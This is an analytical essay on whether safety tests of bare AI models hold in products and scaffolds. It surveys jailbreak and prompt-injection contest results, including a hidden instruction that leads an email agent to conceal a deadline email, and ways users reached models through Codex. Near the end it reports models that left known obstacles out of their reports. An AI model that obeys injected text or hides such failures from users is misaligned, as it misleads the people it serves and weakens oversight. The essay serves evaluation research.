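Early agents were easy to misuse. For *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024), Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues gave chat models trained to refuse harmful requests a web browser to operate. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat. With a browser, plain requests succeeded 74% of the time, and combining several jailbreaks raised that to 100%. The survey also cites a study by Saha and colleagues in which putting a model inside a coding agent made attacks 1.6 times as successful on average.

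GPT-4o is now an old model, and developers have since trained models specifically for agent work. Muse Spark complied with 2.4% of hacking tasks with tools, close to its 1.5% for plain hacking requests in chat, although the two tests used different requests. The large gap in 2024 was therefore not inevitable, but a good record in chat did not prove that a model was safe in a product with a browser.

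Public contests have since subjected agents to far more attacks than any company's own testers could. Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute held one in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models, which played agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had to refuse to buy a gun for a 14-year-old. The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants repeatedly got past every model's limits. The success rate per session, rather than per attempt, was 5.7% for attacks that a user typed directly and 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material.

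*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported on a successor that covered only hidden instructions. An attack now had to do its damage and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. For example, an agent asked to find urgent emails might mark one about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

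This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 27.1%, because the second contest defined success more strictly, counted single attempts and used newer models. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Their participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a stranger planting text on a website usually has neither advantage. Still, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts for every model. They would have levelled off if the attackers had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about five successes.

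Neither contest tested a product with a company's monitoring around it. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that developers need defences outside the model, such as restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part that decides on actions. This supports the kind of restriction that OpenAI put on web addresses in deep research. Later contests should provide more evidence about real products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan's contest recurred through August 2026, and a new three-week bounty targets the agent scaffolds that companies ship.

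### Reaching the model through other software

OpenAI released a small model called GPT-5-Codex-Mini in November 2025. People could use it only in Codex, with API access to follow. One day later, the programmer Simon Willison was sending it prompts from his own program. *Reverse engineering Codex CLI* (Willison, 2025) explains that the command-line version of Codex is open source, so he had Codex modify a copy of itself to send his prompts under his normal subscription. OpenAI's servers still required Codex's standard instructions, but they also accepted his, and the model produced a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, though a very poor one.

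The experiment was harmless, and Willison didn't try to get past any refusals. But his extra instructions went in as a developer message, which Meta treats as a new line of attack once a model has an API. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT agent for conflicts between the user's message and its own system message, and noted that the product didn't support custom developer messages at launch. Narrowing the test this way is sensible if users really can't add such messages, but in Codex a hobbyist got round a similar limit in a day, with a coding agent doing nearly all the work.

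By the following spring, this was hardly a loophole. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it held the model back from the API, saying that "API deployments require different safeguards". Willison (2026) reached the model the same day through his own command-line program and a Codex subscription, as he describes in *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*. An OpenAI employee had already said publicly that the company wanted people to use their subscriptions wherever they liked, including in other developers' coding tools. Willison expected his program's support for outside tools to work too.

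So a subscriber could use their own software and instructions, and probably their own tools, with a model that officially had no API. The main remaining difference from an API was scale, because the subscriber's plan limited usage and a business could not resell the model to thousands of strangers. That may justify separate safeguards for an API, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of unfamiliar prompts and scaffolds, since people could already use both.

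Anthropic took the opposite approach. It also sells its Claude models through an API, so this was not a product-only release, but it wanted flat-rate subscriptions to work only in its own applications. In January 2026 it began blocking programs disguised as its coding agent, Claude Code, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. An Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, said these programs caused bugs and usage patterns that the company couldn't properly diagnose. Outside developers suspected a financial motive, because a month of heavy use on a $200 plan could have cost more than $1,000 through the API. Claude Code also limits how fast a subscriber can use the model, and other software removed that limit so that agents could work through the night.

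Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic stopped letting customers use their subscriptions to run outside agents such as OpenClaw. People could still use Claude in those tools if they paid separately. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* now limits subscription logins to ordinary use of the company's own applications and says the company may enforce this without notice. A company can evidently enforce this limit if it wants to. But Anthropic's January checks banned some customers by mistake, and the company acted only after such tools had become popular. By then, a model that is dangerous in the wrong software would already have been running in it.

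### Patches, rate limits and monitoring

A company that runs its own product can fix a weakness once someone finds it, cap each account's usage and ban people who misuse the model. The record on fixes is good, as the UK institute's seven jailbreaks and HandshakeAI's second round show. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set up a team to fix universal jailbreaks after launch. The team looks for them on social media and in live traffic, and OpenAI pays selected researchers to report them.

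Companies also repair the software around their models. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covered research from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, which had found serious weaknesses in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Codex. All three companies responded with patches or stricter handling of untrusted material. The weaknesses were largely in the scaffolds, so the product layer had given attackers ways in that the bare models don't have. In all these cases, the repairs came after somebody had looked for weaknesses. Companies that can patch their products therefore still need safeguard tests, and the ability to patch is a good reason to start them early.

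The evidence for rate limits as a safeguard is weaker, because attackers can practise elsewhere. After the 2025 contest, the organisers picked 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single try broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten tries broke close to 100% for most models. The agents were simulated, and the attacks had already worked somewhere. But an attacker with a similar collection might have succeeded within the $20 plan's limit of ten deep research queries a month.

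Practising on a weak model doesn't always help an attacker against a stronger one. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the attacks they took from Qwen3 VL, an open model that is easy to attack, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker preparing for a well-defended product therefore needs a well-defended model to practise on, and may find one in the company's own API. A company that keeps its newest model out of the API usually still sells older ones there, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses in the 2025 contest.

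One test of OpenAI's monitoring had encouraging results. OpenAI sent two days of its biosafety testers' conversations through its normal enforcement process, without special treatment for the accounts. Every tester active on those days entered the queue for high-risk cases, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts. The testers were trying to extract as much prohibited biology information as they could, which makes them easier to spot than someone who asks one careful question a week from several accounts. OpenAI listed using multiple accounts among the tricks it expected.

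OpenAI's confidence in bans also depends on how long an attack takes. It assumed that anyone trying to build a biological weapon would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, which would give staff time to notice. If that is right, monitoring can protect against some of the worst misuse even when individual jailbreaks succeed. Monitoring does much less against harms that require only one report from the model, such as helping a stalker find someone's home address.

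## What a product's tools add to a model's abilities

A product restricts a model but also gives it tools, and a tool that helps with ordinary research may help with dangerous research too. According to premise 3, the company's ordinary tests would reveal any ability the model gains this way. Whether they would depends on how closely the tools in the tests match those in the product. OpenAI's tests of deep research are a useful first example because the company ran several of them with and without the model's main tool, the web browser.

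### Hacking contests with and without the web

OpenAI tested deep research on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges from public hacking contests. An in-house expert sorted them by required skill into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. The model worked on a Linux machine stocked with common hacking tools, and OpenAI checked that every challenge was solvable without the web. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported the share that the model solved within 12 tries. The last two columns below are based on single tries instead.

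| Level | 12 tries, no browsing | 12 tries, browsing | One try, browsing | One try, browsing, without runs that found hints or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Over 12 tries, browsing seemed to help the model a lot, especially on the collegiate challenges. But in many runs the model had found crucial steps, or the flag itself, in write-ups of the same challenge. Testers call this contamination, meaning that the score partly reflects what is on the web rather than what the model can work out. OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or answers, and used single tries because some challenges no longer had 12 clean runs. Scores fell at every level, and the difference browsing made shrank to within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing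 might not meaningfully improve the model's hacking.

Counting 12 tries exaggerates contamination because the model needs to find the answer only once. If it finds a write-up in one try out of ten, it has about a 72% chance of finding one within 12 tries (1 − 0.9^12).

OpenAI's correction is sensible but rough. A model may be more likely to search for a write-up when it is stuck. If so, removing the runs where it did leaves too many easy successes in the sample and makes the corrected score too high. But some of the removed runs would have succeeded without the write-up, and losing them makes the score too low. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

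Giving no credit for looking up the answer is also debatable. Criminals often break into systems through known flaws that the owner hasn't fixed, and instructions for exploiting such flaws may be online. An agent that finds and applies them is useful to an attacker. OpenAI's correction is right for targets that nobody has written about, but it may understate the help deep research could give against badly maintained systems. OpenAI's risk rating didn't depend on this point, since even the uncorrected scores fell short of its threshold for High risk.

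Contamination is still a problem for testers. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents real software bugs to repair and at first let them use the web. In 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. That is fine for a study of coding skill, but a safety tester who does the same removes a tool that the product's users will have.

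### Where browsing did help

Testers can leave the browser on when the questions are unpublished. One of OpenAI's biology tests used 350 questions from the organisation SecureBio about virology experiments that had gone wrong, and the answers were not online. With browsing, deep research scored 62% before its final safety training and 55% after it. The higher score was 21 points above GPT-4o's, and every model OpenAI tested beat the average human. OpenAI says browsing helped on this test because the model found useful information on the web.

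Browsing made almost no difference on two other tests about laboratory procedures. In ProtocolQA, the model must say how to fix a common published procedure that contains serious errors, given a description of the failed result. The launched version of deep research scored 28% with browsing and 27% without, well below the median expert's 42%. On BioLP-Bench, which has 800 questions about 11 laboratory procedures, browsing changed the score by 2 points.

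OpenAI doesn't explain why browsing helped on one test and not the others. A likely reason is that the model already knew the common procedures from its training, while troubleshooting a virology experiment can depend on details scattered across specialist papers. If so, browsing helps most in specialised fields, where a company might also be most worried about misuse.

Browsing probably also helps in finding facts about people. On PersonQA, a test of how often a model invents such facts, deep research answered 86% of questions correctly, compared with 55% for o1 and 22% for o3-mini. These are different models, so browsing doesn't account for the whole difference. But OpenAI found that some of deep research's "errors" were correct answers more recent than the answer key, such as a celebrity's new child. A model would be unlikely to give these answers without browsing. The benefit may be smaller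 for private people, since there is usually less information about them online.

OpenAI tested deep research with browsing on. Testing it only without browsing would have underestimated its help with virology. OpenAI also gave the model tools that subscribers didn't get. In the hacking tests it had a full command line and a set of attack tools, while in ChatGPT it could run Python code in a sealed-off environment. OpenAI built custom scaffolds for other tests too.

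Even so, OpenAI considered its results a lower bound. It had also noticed that elaborate custom software could make its existing models considerably more useful for defending networks. The same is very likely true of attacking them.

### The same model in different scaffolds

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found no clear benefit from two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. Its paper *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares models by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own Triframe, which has the model propose several actions and rate them before each step.

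METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier checks with other models had given similar results.

One reason may be that people usually supervise a commercial coding agent and correct it. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex would finish by offering to save its changes if the user wanted, although there was no user. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version built for Codex. It thought the specialised model might do much better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would matter a great deal in a safety test, and it might be hard to detect because these measurements are imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at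 162 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes.

The result was very different on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can take the code and data from a scientific paper, get the code to run and answer questions about the results. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard scaffold, then 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, confirmed the result and compared other Claude models.

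| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

After Kapoor and colleagues corrected errors in the grading, the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rose again, to 95%. The scaffold contributed to the earlier rise from 42% to 78%, but not to this one. Claude Code scored higher than CORE-Agent even though its run cost less, at $87 compared with $169, according to the leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*.

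A tester who had only CORE-Agent would have ranked Opus 4.5 below its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Kapoor and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, were hindering Opus 4.5.

Other research supports the idea that models can come to depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a method for training a model inside an existing scaffold. Training the same model this way raised its score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model developer's scaffold, and by 22.6 points in Codex. Presumably the model was already well adapted to Qwen Code and much less so to Codex.

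When a model is released only inside a product, its developer controls both and can design the model to work with the product. OpenAI, for example, built its Codex models for Codex. An outside tester who runs such a model in a generic scaffold may underestimate its abilities.

For ordinary software repair, though, strong models now seem to do well in almost any scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Opus 4.5 fixed 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a much larger one. The older GPT-4o fixed between 23.2% and 38.8%, depending on the scaffold.

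Liu and Han did the most careful comparison of scaffolds. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs unchanged. On 45 hard bugs, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 fixed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome on 13% of the bugs, but so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the outcome on 26%. Many small differences that people attribute to scaffolds are therefore probably noise.

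Even this study had exceptions. OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two scaffolds with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a long answer was cut short. With a DeepSeek model on the hard bugs, OpenCode did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent. A tester couldn't have predicted either result from the other models' scores.

Scaffolds can make more difference on open-ended tasks. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 33.7% of a set of bugs in mini-SWE-agent and 34.3% in OpenCode. On the harder task of rebuilding whole programs from scratch, with a working copy of each to examine, it scored 45.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 52.8% in Claude Code. Qwen3.7-Max went from 42.9% to 52.3%. Weaker models didn't reliably benefit from Claude Code's richer scaffold, so a test on last year's model may not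 show how much a product's scaffold will help this year's model.

Hu and colleagues then added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Subagents, which are extra copies of the model with their own assignments, raised the two models' scores by 4.5 and 5.9 points when the assignments suited the task. General-purpose subagents lowered the scores. Compressing the record of earlier work also lowered them, probably because it removed details the model needed later. In one case, Qwen3.7-Max ran the original program 133 times without learning its main functions, and the version it wrote passed only 25% of the tests. With all the added features, it ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%.

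Breaking into an unfamiliar network is more like this task than like fixing a known bug, because an attacker also has to explore a system and decide what to try next. The small effects of scaffolds on bug repair are therefore poor evidence that scaffolds don't matter for hacking.

Other comparisons also show large effects from the choice of scaffold. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that, on a harder set of bugs, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace on GAIA, a test of general assistants, in which switching among three scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 28 points. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks, choosing a scaffold for each model worked better than using the best single scaffold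 for all. Testers who want to know the most a model can do need to try several scaffolds.

### When an API test covers the product

A company could argue that it tests its models through an API, where testers can attach any tools they like, so the product can only be less dangerous than what was tested. Meta has made a similar argument for Muse Spark. Whether the argument holds depends on which tools the testers build.

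Let A(s) be the model's success rate at some dangerous task in setup s. Let P be all the setups that the product allows, Q all the setups that the API allows, and T the setups that the testers actually try. If the API can reproduce everything in the product, then P lies within Q, and

max A over P ≤ max A over Q.

But the testers see only the best result in T. Since T also lies within Q,

max A over T ≤ max A over Q.

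The product's best result and the testers' best result are both below the same limit, but either could be higher than the other. An API test therefore gives an upper bound on the product's risk only if testers can use the API to rebuild everything the product lets the model do, and either do so or try something at least as effective. They also need to test the same version of the model, with at least as much compute as the product uses and no stricter safeguards.

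The results from Hu and colleagues show how the bound can fail even when the API is flexible enough. Suppose a company sells Qwen3.7-Max only inside a coding product that has all the features Hu and colleagues added. Testers reach the model through an internal API and give it only a command line, although they could have written the added features themselves, since these are ordinary software. The testers would measure 42.9% on the program-rebuilding task, while users would get 50.3%.

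A private tool is harder for outside testers to replicate. For example, an assistant might be able to search the posts on its owner's social network, including old photos and comments that no public search engine covers. A stalker could ask it which gym a woman goes to. The API gives access to the same model but not to the posts, so no prompt or scaffold would let an outside tester find the answer. The model could get a perfect score for harmlessness on this question just because it lacked the data. To test for this harm, the company's own testers would have to connect the real search tool.

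If an assistant remembers earlier conversations, someone can collect a dangerous plan in harmless-looking pieces over several weeks. A test that begins every conversation with no memory of earlier ones misses this. Testers who anticipate the problem can imitate memory by pasting in old conversations.

In one mild case, the deep research API left out the steps in which ChatGPT clarifies and rewrites a user's question. A tester who sent a short, vague question through the API might have got a worse report than a subscriber who typed it into ChatGPT. A tester can rebuild those steps with an extra model and a good prompt, but rebuilding a product with several agents working in parallel, like Meta's multi-agent version of Muse Spark, would take much more work.

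Underestimating a model's score by a few points matters little if the model is very bad at the task, but it matters more the closer the model is to a dangerous threshold. If a company's threshold were 60% on a test like CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 would have scored well below it in the standard scaffold and well above it in Claude Code.

A product-only release makes ability testing easier, because the company knows exactly which scaffold its customers will use and can test the model in it. With modest effort, it can therefore make premise 3 true by testing the model both with the product's real tools and in the strongest scaffold its testers can build. It still needs the testers' scaffold if subscribers can connect the model to other software, as they could with Codex.

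### Testing with the safeguards off

One drawback of testing a model's abilities in the finished product is that the model may refuse to answer. Deep research, for example, scored zero on the physical steps of making a biological weapon because it refused. A tester with only the launched version couldn't have told whether the model lacked the knowledge or was withholding it, and someone with a good jailbreak might later have found out which.

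Testers who want to measure a model's abilities often ask for a version with fewer safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models with developers' cybersecurity filters switched off, and has given models access to the open internet, as a capable human attacker would have. It describes itself as a trusted testing partner and notes that the public doesn't get the models under these conditions.

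In November 2026 the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in this way. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models.

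| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of ability, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a one in 20 chance of achieving them. The institute considered the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High".

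The way the models worked also bears on premise 3. According to Constantin, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen before in its simulated networks. Leaving a hacking tool out of a product gives less protection if the model can write the tool itself. The model still needs somewhere to run its code and a connection to the target. A coding agent with a command line and internet access provides both, but deep research's sealed-off Python environment would remain a real obstacle.

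The table does not predict what customers can do. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Measuring what customers could do would require a safeguard test of the full product.

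Comparisons between models need similar care. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes tests in which government agencies compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with American models whose outer safeguards were off. Kimi K3 failed to take control of a component of Google's Chrome browser in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average. For the American models, these results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Kimi K3's developer, however, has published the model, so people can run it on their own computers, where any filters on the company's own service don't apply.

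Even with the safeguards off, testers may not see everything a model can do. In a study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, the AI Security Institute varied how much text each model could process while attacking two simulated systems. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance showed no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get the improvement. If a test stops at 10 million tokens but the product lets a subscriber's agent use more, the agent can outperform the test result without any new tools.

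## Whether safety results carry over from model to product

A product can make a model less safe than it was in testing, as Meta AI's system prompt did when it made Muse Spark easier to jailbreak. Premise 4, that safety measured on the bare model holds in the product, can also fail when nobody is attacking. Inside a scaffold, a model might flatter its users more, rely more on stereotypes or refuse more harmless requests. Companies usually measure these tendencies by sending questions straight to the model and grading the answers, so their scores don't show whether a scaffold makes them worse.

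### The same questions through three scaffolds

In the independent study *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put largely the same questions to six models, both directly through an API and through three scaffolds. The models, in the versions available in February 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras left out GPT-5.3, a coding model, because OpenAI was then offering it only in the Codex app.

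Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. The questions came from four sets:

- BBQ has 800 questions about short passages that invite a stereotype. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the model should say so.
- TruthfulQA has 817 factual questions that tempt the model to repeat common misconceptions.
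- XSTest and OR-Bench together supplied 500 requests. The model should refuse 125 of them and answer the other 375, which are harmless but often sound dangerous.
- The sycophancy set has 500 opinion questions in which the user's own views are clear. The model passes if it doesn't choose the answer that would please the user. Gringras added this set in an amendment to the registration, after realising that the original questions tested something else.

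One scaffold was a simple ReAct loop with a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it once. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, and a separate call to the model answered each one without seeing the original question. A final call read the original question and these answers, then gave the result.

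Across 60,112 scored answers, the models behaved safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within 2 points of each other as practically equivalent, and both scaffolds' scores were within that margin of the direct score. With map-reduce, the rate was 68.6%, which is 7.3 points lower than when asked directly, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

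### Answer options that went missing

Much of the drop seems to come from how map-reduce handles multiple-choice questions, which made up three of the four sets. Suppose a BBQ passage mentions a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone, and asks which of them found the phone difficult. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "can't be determined". A worker might receive only the sub-question "Who usually finds phone apps harder to use?" and reasonably answer that older people do. The final call then has evidence pointing to the grandfather that did not come from the passage.

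Gringras traced the input to each call in a sample of runs. The answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Gringras then retested five of the models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, adding the options to every worker's prompt.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, asked directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
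|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the five models lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. That share may overstate the role of the missing options, because the new prompt also told the workers to consider them. Gringras calls the loss of options a plausible explanation for part of the decline, though it explains none of the decline for Llama 4.

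Users of a research assistant seldom ask multiple-choice questions, so they wouldn't lose answer options in this way, but they could lose other information. Someone might ask for advice on treating a migraine and mention that she is pregnant. If a scaffold gives one worker only the sub-question "What is the usual dose of this drug?", the answer may be correct in general but wrong for her. Direct tests can't detect this failure because they always give the model the whole question.

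Direct tests can also make a model look worse than it is in a product. Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, the models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. On BBQ, the rate of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. Software matched the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the grading.

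The model that did best also changed with the question format. GPT-5.2 had the highest sycophancy score on multiple-choice questions, and Opus 4.6 had the highest on open-ended ones. People mostly type open-ended questions into chat products, so a company choosing a model for one could pick the wrong model if it relied on multiple-choice results.

### Why the averages mislead

Map-reduce hardly changed sycophancy on average, but its effect varied widely between models. In the table below, a higher score means the model resisted the user's opinion more often. Gemini is missing because Gringras excluded its results, which came from an older Gemini model.

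| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus 4.6 went from first place to third, and Llama 4 nearly tripled its score on the same questions. A developer who read only the bottom row would conclude that map-reduce is harmless for sycophancy, which is badly wrong for both models.

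Gringras looked for a reason in the sub-questions. When these included the user's politics, values or stated opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Opus 4.6 carried such details into its sub-questions for about half the items and Llama 4 for about a quarter, which fits the pattern. But DeepSeek did so more often than Opus and lost only 4.2 points. Gringras also came up with this analysis after seeing the data, so the explanation is tentative.

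The critic's small average effect also combines gains on some tests with a large loss on another. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores from 83.5% to 87.6%. On BBQ, it made models slightly better at identifying when a passage didn't contain the answer, but when the passage did contain it, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A product with this critic might look less prejudiced in a test but fail to give users information plainly stated in their own documents.

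An average score can also improve while one model becomes less safe. Map-reduce improved the combined XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4 points, partly because GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusal rate on the 125 requests it should have refused also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, so it failed to refuse 14 more of them.

Gringras calculated that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The benchmark figure is large mainly because some of these tests are much harder than others, while the scaffold figure is small partly because gains for one model cancel losses for another. A company ships one model in one scaffold, so the scaffold could affect its product's results more than the 0.5% figure suggests.

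### Generic scaffolds and mild tests

The study's scaffolds were simple and generic, without the web search, memory or carefully tuned prompts of a commercial product. With ReAct, the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs Gringras had records for. The finding that ReAct changed little is therefore weak evidence about deep research or Codex, where the model does most of its work with tools.

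A small trial with popular agent software suggests that the details of a scaffold strongly affect safety scores. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but 4 points in a map-reduce scaffold built with the LangChain toolkit, where the workers could see the original question. A safety result may therefore not hold for a product even if the test used the same type of scaffold.

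The study didn't test whether scaffolds make models more willing to help with weapons or hacking, or to deceive the people overseeing them. Flattery and stereotyping are milder failings, and nobody knows whether scaffolds affect the more serious ones in the same way. Gringras reasons that if even these well-understood properties are sensitive to test conditions, it is unclear whether testers can reliably measure catastrophic risks in agents. This is a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't indicate what the results would be.

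Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Without Opus in the analysis, the map-reduce drop shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, and the tiny effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Opus could still have had a subtler advantage if its tendencies shaped the prompts or the rules for reading answers. An independent team would have to rebuild the software to rule this out.

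Some other studies that Gringras cites found larger effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that safety training did not prevent misaligned behaviour when a model moved from chat to agent work. Rosser and Foerster, by contrast, used an automated search to design multi-agent scaffolds that improved safety by 79.4%. A scaffold can therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on its design.

### Instructions that repair a model

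A product's instructions can matter more than the number of steps in its scaffold. In a second experiment, Gringras compared three scaffolds that made the same four calls to the model and differed only in wording. With the mildest wording, BBQ scores stayed within 4 points of the scores without a scaffold. With wording that strongly urged the model to look for bias, scores fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Models more often answered that they couldn't tell, even when the passage gave the answer. Similar wording that urged models to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six, by as much as 18.7 points (for Llama 4).

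OpenAI used instructions to fix a fault in two models released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI found both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". For example, an agent asked to total a year's sales from twelve spreadsheets might find that the one for March is missing and hand over a total without mentioning it, leaving the user with no reason to doubt the wrong figure.

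According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions that the company added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions without retraining the models. A test of the bare model would therefore overstate the problem for Codex users.

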